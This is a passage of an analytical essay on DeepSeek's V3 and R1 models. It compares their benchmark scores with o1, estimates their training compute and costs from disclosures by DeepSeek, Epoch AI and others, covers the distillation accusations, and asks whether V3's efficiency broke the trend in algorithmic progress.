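| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 63.4 | **65.9** |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 48.9 | **49.2** |
| Aider | Editing code | **61.7** | 53.3 |

OpenAI's o1 leads on six of the eleven rows. Two of those six rows report the same Codeforces result, so each model leads on five separate tests. R1 leads by at most 2.5 points, and its largest deficits are 17 points on SimpleQA and 8 on Aider.

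DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. Companies also tend to publish the tests that suit them, so Epoch AI guessed that o1 was still slightly better overall. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had left out the benchmarks on which R1 was not ahead, but the table includes benchmarks of that kind.

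A model can do well on an old exam because the questions were in its training data. The 2025 AIME gives a cleaner comparison because its questions came out after DeepSeek had trained R1. OpenAI's o1 solved 80 per cent of them and R1 solved 75 per cent, so R1 had learned to solve this kind of problem, though it was perhaps a little behind o1. Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown results from o1's successor, o3, that were far better than either model's.

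### Why the price says little

DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, about 27 times as much. Prices include the seller's profit, so this gap does not measure efficiency alone, though many people read it that way. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's large margins explained most of the difference and that DeepSeek was selling at close to cost. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was forgoing profit on R1 to gain market share. They also pointed out that Google's reasoning model Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, released a month earlier, was priced lower than R1.

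DeepSeek's own prices follow its costs only loosely. When R1 came out, V3's output was discounted from $1.10 to $0.30 per million tokens. R1 has the same design and needs the same arithmetic for a token at the same point in a text, yet DeepSeek charged twice V3's normal price for it, and seven times the discounted one. R1's longer answers make its average token somewhat more expensive to produce, but hardly seven times as expensive. Even with a perfect measure of running cost, we could not work out the training compute from it.

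### What the reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek's January paper gave no compute figure for R1, so Epoch AI estimated one for the R1-Zero stage. It took the number of steps (about 8,000) and the average answer length (about 4,000 tokens) from the paper's graphs. The paper did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. It allowed 8 operations per active parameter per token, 4 to generate the answer and 4 to learn from it:

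8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the chips had run as fast as they did in V3's pre-training, this would have taken about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1 million. Epoch AI warned that the batch size was the largest source of error in its estimate.

The journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025, after peer review, and this one gives the cost.

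| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5 per cent of V3's chip time. It leaves out V3 itself, the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips, and two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

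Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero was too high by a factor of five, which is respectable given how little information was available. But the batch settings show that the estimate was close partly by luck.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
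| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

R1-Zero wrote about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed. With the rest of the formula unchanged, its reinforcement learning comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of V3's pre-training. Spread over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 17 trillion operations per second per chip, a twentieth of the speed in pre-training. The true figure is higher if the average answer was longer than 4,000 tokens, which is quite possible, since DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in the run. Epoch AI had dismissed even a fivefold drop in speed as unrealistic. It overestimated both the number of operations and the speed at which the chips would perform them, and the two errors largely cancelled.

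Training was probably this slow because a model writes its answers one token at a time. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers in each round and then used them for 16 updates. The run took 198 hours for 650 rounds, or about 18 minutes per round. For most of the run, answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and one of that length takes 11 minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek was serving R1 to the public. Many chips must have been mostly idle while the longest answers finished.

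Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the absence of a compute figure for R1 was "not an accident". They argued that generating synthetic data and running reinforcement learning at this scale would take a lot of compute, and that the figure would reveal more chips than DeepSeek had suggested. But the run DeepSeek later disclosed used 512 chips, a quarter of V3's cluster, and creating the data took only 5,000 GPU-hours.

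These hours are plausible, although DeepSeek is the only source for them and a journal's referees do not inspect computer logs. At 4,000 tokens each, 5.3 million answers come to 21 billion tokens, which would have cost an outside customer about $23,000 at V3's normal price. By comparison, $202,000 for R1-Zero is not suspiciously low. Patel and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the research behind a model costs far more than its final run.

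### Why several companies could match o1

DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months. Amodei attributed this to the method being new. Companies had spent years scaling up pre-training, and each further gain had become expensive. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was at the start of its scaling curve, where spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong pre-trained model could afford that, so for a while several could produce good reasoning models. Amodei expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

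Amodei gave no measurements, but DeepSeek's later disclosure fits his account well. DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, which is within the range he named, and the training raised the model's AIME score fivefold. Patel and colleagues gave much the same explanation and also expected the gap between leaders and followers to widen again. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that other companies followed o1 within months, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

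If Amodei is right, R1 provides little evidence about the speed of algorithmic progress after September 2024, because the large advance was the new kind of training, which OpenAI had already developed. R1 does show how quickly and cheaply that advance spread. Epoch AI puts R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offers 4 × 10²⁵ as a "speculative guesstimate" for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. If so, the tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the base models, and is due to V3 rather than to anything DeepSeek did in January.

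DeepSeek contributed by publishing a training recipe that worked. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### The distillation dispute

Another explanation for R1's low cost is that DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed this. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) describes the memo as a warning about new, disguised methods of collecting outputs to train R1's successor.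 Seetharaman and Arámburo, who covered the memo for Reuters, define distillation slightly differently, as having the stronger model grade the newer model's answers.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts were requests for Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others were requests to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

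The roughly 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are far fewer than the 13 million that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, another Chinese company, but they could still matter. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, DeepSeek obtained 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of the 4.3 billion in the 800,000 examples used to train R1.

Just Security, a legal and policy journal, concluded from Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models, but the disclosures are weak evidence that it is true of R1. Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges and does not mention R1, and the press accounts of OpenAI's memo are mostly about what came after R1.

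DeepSeek denied the charge during peer review, telling the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that V3's pre-training text contained web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, but says DeepSeek did not include them deliberately. V3's pre-training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1, so those answers came from OpenAI's earlier models. Outsiders cannot check these claims because DeepSeek has not released the data.

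Several things make the denial believable. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. R1-Zero came close to o1 on AIME without a fine-tuning stage in which copied examples could have been added. DeepSeek also ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. The result scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. That is far below R1's score, but the model is small and had no o1 outputs to learn from. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that reinforcement learning alone was probably enough.

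### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek's own experiments give some idea of how much copying helps. It fine-tuned several smaller models, without any reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
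| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The most useful comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter models, which started from the same base model. One was trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other was trained only on R1's answers, in two or three passes, and scored 26 points higher on AIME. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, those passes took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training.

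How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The smallest distilled model beats GPT-4o on mathematics but is far behind it on graduate-level science. Epoch AI estimates from these models that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. It guesses that the saving across a broad set of abilities is several-fold, probably less than tenfold, but calls the evidence patchy. Epoch AI's essay says DeepSeek trained the small models on R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper says they learned from the text alone, which an outsider could also get from a rival's public service. A White House memo on Chinese distillation by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also suggested that the gains are narrow. According to ASIS International, it warned of products that seem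 comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

If DeepSeek did use o1's outputs, and this cut the cost of R1's post-training tenfold, then without them the post-training would have cost about $3 million instead of $294,000. V3 and R1 together would have cost about $8.5 million instead of $5.9 million, which is still a small total. But if R1 relied on o1 in this way, it would be evidence only of catch-up progress, because a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. If R1-Zero learned as DeepSeek describes, the method needs no stronger model, and the leading companies could use it to improve on their own best models.

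The OpenAI answers in V3's pre-training text raise the same problem on a larger scale, because pre-training used nearly all of V3's compute. They may have made V3 better than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training otherwise would have, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say by how much. But Llama 3.1 also learned from the open web, so these stray answers probably explain little of the elevenfold difference in training compute between the two models.

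## What the $5.6 million figure counts

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows the calculation in a table.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
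| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is roughly what a customer would have paid for the same chip time. DeepSeek used its own cluster and, as Data Center Dynamics noted, did not rent the servers. A different rental rate would change the figure, but not its order of magnitude. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips. At those rates, V3's chip time would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

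A rental price normally covers the purchase of the chips, electricity and upkeep for the hours rented, so the figure includes some hardware costs. It leaves out salaries, data and everything DeepSeek did before the official run. The V3 report says in the same paragraph as the total that it is "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". During post-training, DeepSeek also used an early R1-series model to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 GPU-hours do not seem to include the cost of making that model.

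Many people missed or ignored the exclusion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* relays a complaint from Bank of America that the $5.58 million claim was "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, although DeepSeek had disclosed this itself. Interconnects' newsletter post *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally said that the "cited numbers are not yet true". A note added after a reader pointed out the exclusion says that this phrase referred to the public reaction, not to DeepSeek's report. Some news coverage kept the caveat, including heise online's *DeepSeek*.

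### Four measures of cost

The "cost" of an AI model can mean at least four things. For DeepSeek, the largest is almost 300 times the smallest.

| Measure | DeepSeek | US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, at rental prices | $5.6 million for V3 | "A few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; about $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B |
| All compute spent on developing the model | Not published; perhaps $17–58 million for V3 | About $5 billion for all of OpenAI's research and training in 2024 |
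| The company's spending in a year | About $140 million in 2025 | About $9.7 billion for Anthropic in 2025 |
| Purchase price of the chips | $1–1.6 billion, shared with a hedge fund | Roughly $2–3 billion for xAI's Colossus cluster |

Only the V3 figure comes from a developer's full account of its own training run. The Llama figure is Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours multiplied by DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, so the two figures are directly comparable.

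The Claude figure comes from Amodei, who declined to give an exact number. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost four to nine times as much as V3. Amodei did not explain how Anthropic prices its compute, and as a competitor he had a reason to make the gap look small. He did say that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in Sonnet's training, so no cost of that kind is missing from the figure.

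### How much research the figure leaves out

DeepSeek has never published how much compute it used to develop V3, but its ablation tests give a minimum. To compare 8-bit with 16-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters twice, on roughly a trillion tokens each time. If that model had 21 billion active parameters, like the similar-sized V2, the two runs took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This one test therefore used 8 per cent as much compute as V3's pre-training, and DeepSeek ran several tests with models of this size.

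Most experiments are smaller, but there are far more of them. Interconnects describes the usual practice as thousands of runs on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with only promising ideas tried on larger ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 1.3 per cent of V3's pre-training compute, so about 80 such runs would equal it. The newsletter's author, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, guesses that pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. With the final run added, that comes to about $17 million to $28 million. Post-training also involves experiments that usually go uncounted. The author's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3, and the usual accounting would include only the last.

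Evidence from other companies suggests a larger multiple. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs of each company's released models would have cost and divided that by the company's disclosed total. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI, which was based on reports of OpenAI's compute expenses and Epoch AI's own estimates for the models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

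| Company | Research and training compute in a year | Share spent on final runs | V3's total at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $25 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $45 million |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58 million |

The last column is an illustration, because nobody knows DeepSeek's share. The shares are also uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training compute went into a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. If they exclude video models from the final runs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips stand idle more often during research than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

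Even so, the three companies differ enormously in size, and each spent less than a quarter of its research and training compute on the models it released, so it would be surprising if DeepSeek spent a quarter or more. The compute behind V3 therefore probably cost several times $5.6 million, perhaps ten times.

### What DeepSeek spends in a year

Soon after V3's release, Interconnects guessed that a year of operations cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million. Better evidence came in August 2026 from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, which cites two people with knowledge of the company's finances. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that report put DeepSeek's 2025 net loss at 935 million yuan. Revenue that year was only about 50 million yuan, so expenses were close to 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million.

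In a Chinese account of the report, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, 张 writes that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025, both renting servers and buying chips. This spending can exceed the year's total expenses because companies usually spread the cost of equipment they buy over several years.

These figures cast doubt on Amodei's claim in January 2025 that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of US laboratories. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The total is about 70 times DeepSeek's expenses that year. Amodei was writing before most of the growth in spending, but OpenAI had already spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. His claim would hold only if DeepSeek had spent far more in 2024 than in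 2025.

One possible defence of the claim is that DeepSeek's accounts may not show everything it uses. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, shares staff and computers with it. If High-Flyer owns the older chips, their cost may appear in its accounts rather than DeepSeek's.

### What the chips cost

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from Patel and colleagues. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The Hopper family also includes the H20, a later version for China. High-Flyer and DeepSeek used these chips for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training.

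The authors wrote "we believe" of the chip count and were "confident" only that DeepSeek's hardware spending exceeded $500 million. The detailed model behind their estimates is a commercial product, so most readers cannot check it. Interconnects mentions a different range, equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older and slower chip. Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000 but warned that it might not be true, and he corrected his earlier statement that all of them were H100s. He put their price at around $1 billion and said that Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, was two to three times as large, which gives the $2–3 billion in the table of cost measures.

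The accounts reported in 2026 fit the higher estimate poorly. If DeepSeek owned $1.6 billion of servers and spread the cost over five years, it would record $320 million a year in depreciation, more than twice its total expenses in 2025. Either Patel and colleagues overestimated the hardware or High-Flyer bears much of the cost. The $944 million is also too large for DeepSeek's operating costs in one year, so it presumably covers several years.

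Even if the estimate is right, it provides little information about V3. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's official training used 0.6 per cent of that. That left plenty of computing time for research, but no one outside the two firms knows how they divided the rest between experiments, customers and trading.

### Comparisons that mix two measures

Amodei objected to the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million "what cost US AI companies billions". That comparison sets DeepSeek's final run against other companies' total spending. V3's final run cost about a ninth to a quarter as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and an eleventh as much as Llama 3.1 405B's. These savings are large, but much smaller than the thousandfold saving the first comparison implies.

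Critics of DeepSeek made the same mistake in reverse. Wccftech, a technology news site, used the estimates of Patel and colleagues to report a cost about four hundred times higher than the markets had first thought. The number seems to come from adding the $1.6 billion and the $944 million and dividing by $6 million. But DeepSeek and High-Flyer went on using the servers after V3 was finished, so the servers' full price shouldn't be charged to that one model.

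Patel and colleagues are more careful, comparing the $6 million to one item in a product's parts list. They point out that Anthropic would not need to raise billions if a model cost only as much as its final run. This is a good reason to doubt that $6 million is enough to start a leading AI company, but it is not evidence that V3's final run cost more than that.

The confusion returned in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 cost of turning V3 into R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared this sum with Amodei's 2024 projection that a new model might one day cost more than $100 billion. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasted it with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about models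 trained from scratch, and on that basis R1 cost $5.9 million, including the cost of training V3.

### Whether DeepSeek understated the figure

DeepSeek disclosed that the $5.6 million figure excludes research costs, so the figure can be false only if the final run took more than 2.788 million GPU-hours or if each GPU-hour was worth much more than $2.

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported its GPU-hours, and thought the reported figure rather high for such a model. The assumptions that Denain and Wu use for other developers give a similar result. They assume that an H800 has a peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second in 8-bit training and expect developers to achieve 15 to 35 per cent of it. V3's pre-training should then have taken between 1.7 and 4.0 million GPU-hours, a range that includes the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported.

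Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, tried to predict the figure from the model's dimensions. William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, starts from a standard Transformer with *L* layers, in which each token is a list of *d* numbers and the model reads *n* tokens at once. Training on one token then takes about

$$L\,(36d^2 + 6nd)$$

operations. The first term is for the parameters and the second for attention. With V3's 61 layers, lists of 7,168 numbers and an assumed text length of 32,000 tokens, Press calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole run. He assumes chips that perform 300 trillion operations per second and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. He calls the agreement "remarkably good".

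Some of that agreement is luck. Press counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count them as two, so his formula gives too few hours. He also assumes texts of 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek did nearly all of V3's pre-training on texts of 4,000, so he overstates the computation needed for attention. Correcting both gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and 3.4 million GPU-hours, about a fifth more than DeepSeek reported. That is still close for such a simple formula, and chips slightly faster than Press assumed would explain the difference.

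Press's dollar estimate is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's. He prices a chip at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, which covers little beyond its purchase. He notes that full operating costs could add 50 to 100 per cent. That would bring the price to between $1.71 and $2.28 an hour, so DeepSeek's $2 looks reasonable.

These checks all depend on the number of training tokens, which outsiders cannot verify. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but as Amodei points out in a footnote, no one can tell from the finished model how much text DeepSeek used. Press argues that DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens is close to the 13.4 trillion that a well-known rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, recommends for V3. This is weak support, because developers do not keep to the rule. Meta used almost 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, and Alibaba used 250 for Qwen2.5 72B.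 The total token counts for those two models, 15.6 trillion and 18 trillion, are better support because they show that DeepSeek's figure was ordinary for a large model in 2024.

If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, but the reported hours were correct, each chip would have had to perform about 680 trillion useful operations per second, a third of the H100's theoretical peak in 8-bit training. That would be very hard with a mixture of experts, though not impossible. These checks only test whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other, so they would all still pass if DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the hours in its report.

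DeepSeek had a motive to look efficient. Interconnects remarks that a Chinese company short of chips would naturally want to advertise doing more with less. But even if V3's final run had taken twice the reported hours, it would have cost $11 million, still less than a fifth of what Llama's cost. More likely, DeepSeek reported the number honestly and many people used it for something it does not measure.

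### Which measure bears on algorithmic progress

The compute of the final run, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is the right measure to use when estimating how fast training methods improve. Ho and colleagues did not count the experiments behind the models in their data, so counting V3's experiments would bias the comparison against it.

A figure in dollars would also reflect cheaper hardware. Press cites an estimate that the price of a given amount of chip computing halves about every two years, which alone makes the same training run about 1.4 times cheaper each year.

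The $5.576 million for V3's final run excludes the cost of discovering the methods it depends on. Patel and colleagues write that one of these, multi-head latent attention, took a whole team several months, plus the GPU time for its experiments. If final runs of a given quality became cheaper while the research behind each improvement became more expensive, figures like this would show only the first trend. 张 reports that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, nine times as much as in the whole of 2025.

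The omission also makes V3 look easier to reproduce than it was. A company with $5.6 million and 2,048 chips could not simply have trained its own V3 in January 2025, because DeepSeek had not released its data or training code. Interconnects argues that the figure would be true at face value only if DeepSeek had released both. Without them, a newcomer would have had to hire people to solve many of the same problems again, though the technical report would have spared them some of the work.

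DeepSeek may have avoided some of these costs itself. Denain and Wu expect a company that is catching up to skip many experiments and so use a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's even though Z.ai also trails the leaders. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. DeepSeek's share would be a useful fourth case, because V3 combined borrowed ideas with methods that DeepSeek had to test itself.

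## Early 2025: a break in the trend or a point on it

DeepSeek's disclosures put V3's training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Calculating a rate of progress from that figure also requires an earlier model of similar ability, its training compute, and the time between the two models. Most people who argued about V3 in early 2025 accepted DeepSeek's numbers and disagreed largely because they were comparing V3 with different earlier models.

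### The case for a break

On the day DeepSeek released V3, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that the company had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget". In the post, which Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 Achieves Frontier AI Performance at a Fraction of the Cost* reproduces, he added that this level of capability was supposed to take closer to 16,000 chips, while DeepSeek used 2,048. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery called V3 "shockingly cheap to train" and said the cost had surprised him, though he found it plausible. In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, Timothy B. Lee called it "stunningly cheap" but saw no single breakthrough behind the low cost.

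Investors used stronger language, mostly about R1. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*) and ranked it among the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen (Calcalist, *One of the most amazing breakthroughs*). Sputnik was a rival's success that Americans had not expected, so the comparison is more about China catching up than about the pace of research.

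None of these people calculated a rate of progress, but comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives one. V3 came out five months later and did about as well with 11.5 times less compute. Progress at 3× or 4× a year would have cut the compute by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.8 over those five months. Even 64× a year, the fast end of the range that Ho and colleagues gave, would have cut it by a factor of 5.7.

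Meta's reaction supports the same view. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes press reports that Meta had set up several "war rooms" to dissect DeepSeek's work, and that its managers feared the next Llama would be worse than DeepSeek's model. If costs were falling this fast as a matter of routine, a company with far more chips should have seen it coming. (An anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta employee, blamed poor organisation, in which case the surprise says more about Meta than about the trend.)

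The fall in Nvidia's share price is weaker evidence. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* summarises a MarketWatch article about Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger who on 24 January made the case for betting against Nvidia, partly because of DeepSeek. Two well-known investors with more than four million followers between them shared his post. Lee doubts that DeepSeek caused the fall, since R1 had already been out for a week. He suspects that traders had heard about planned tariffs on Taiwanese chips, though he admits he can't prove it. Whatever the cause, the share price reflects how much investors expect Nvidia to sell, and cheaper training could raise or lower those sales.

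Others thought the real break was R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples. Thompson considered it a bigger deal than R1, and a commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, wondered whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. Comparing training costs cannot settle whether R1-Zero was a break, because that claim is about a new method.

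### The case for the trend

Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs were "on-trend at best and probably not even that". Besides running a competitor, he had a political reason to want that conclusion, since he wrote in a footnote that the essay's main goal was "to defend export control policies". It is harder to argue that DeepSeek has made chip export controls pointless if V3 looks ordinary.

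Epoch AI, which does not sell a competing model, came to a similar view. In an essay on compute spending, it called V3 impressive but wrote that the improvement "should not be viewed as highly unusual". It cited the estimate that pre-training efficiency improves about 3× a year and added that better post-training would make total progress faster. But in the same passage it described V3 as matching or beating Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the compute. At 3× a year, a tenfold saving takes 25 months, and Llama had been out for only five months when V3 was released. The annual rate and the tenfold saving can both be right only if Llama was unusually inefficient for its date or V3 was unusually efficient.

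Patel and colleagues compared V3 with GPT-4o, which was seven months old by then, and were not surprised that a newer model needed less compute. They put algorithmic progress at 4× a year and wrote that Amodei thought it could be 10×. But in his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei also guessed 4× a year. He used 10× for rare single innovations and for the drop in price from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Patel and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek had found innovations "that leading labs have not yet been able to achieve". These could be part of the trend rather than a break from it, because a trend in efficiency is made up of innovations, and some company has to be first with each of them. Patel and colleagues considered DeepSeek unique in being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability, and expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025.

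Second Thoughts took a position in between, calling DeepSeek's work a "weird" data point and suggesting that general advances in algorithms, a sharp team and the ease of imitation could together explain V3. It also reported a remark from a closed meeting of Chinese AI investors and researchers in January 2025 that followers need about a tenth of the compute that pioneers do. That would explain nearly all of the gap between V3 and Llama, but nobody at the meeting seems to have shown where the number came from. The tenfold saving also overlaps with the trend, because the 3× estimate already includes some of the advantage of going second.

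### Amodei's calculation

Amodei's argument amounts to a simple test:

$$\text{expected cost ratio} = r^{\,t} \times g$$

Here *r* is the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year, and *t* is the number of years between the two models. The last term, *g*, adjusts for any difference in capability. For example, *g* is 2 if the newer model is weaker and the older one could have matched it with half the compute it used. The newer model is on trend if the formula roughly predicts how many times more the older one cost.

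Amodei took *r* as about 4 and treated the leading US models as about a year old. He guessed that V3 was weaker by a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, which he called "quite generous" to the model. The expected cost ratio is then 4 × 2 = 8, so it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

| Version of the test | Annual factor | Months between models | Capability gap | Expected ratio |
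|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's | 4 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Longer gap from Amodei's training dates | 4 | 10 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Shorter gap from Amodei's training dates | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 12 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Slow end of their range | 1.5 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Progress at 10× a year | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| No capability gap | 4 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Twice Amodei's capability gap | 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

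The second and third rows use dates from the same essay. Amodei writes that Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay and that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. He concludes that V3 was close to US models 7 to 10 months older. A gap of a full year is therefore slightly too long, and using it helps his case.

If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, it cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. At Amodei's ratio of 8, V3 is on trend or behind it as long as Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million. With the shorter intervals, that limit drops to between $25 million and $35 million. Readers cannot check Amodei's "probably not even that" without Sonnet's exact cost. But on these assumptions V3 was not far ahead of the trend, because even if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 would be ahead by a factor of two at most.

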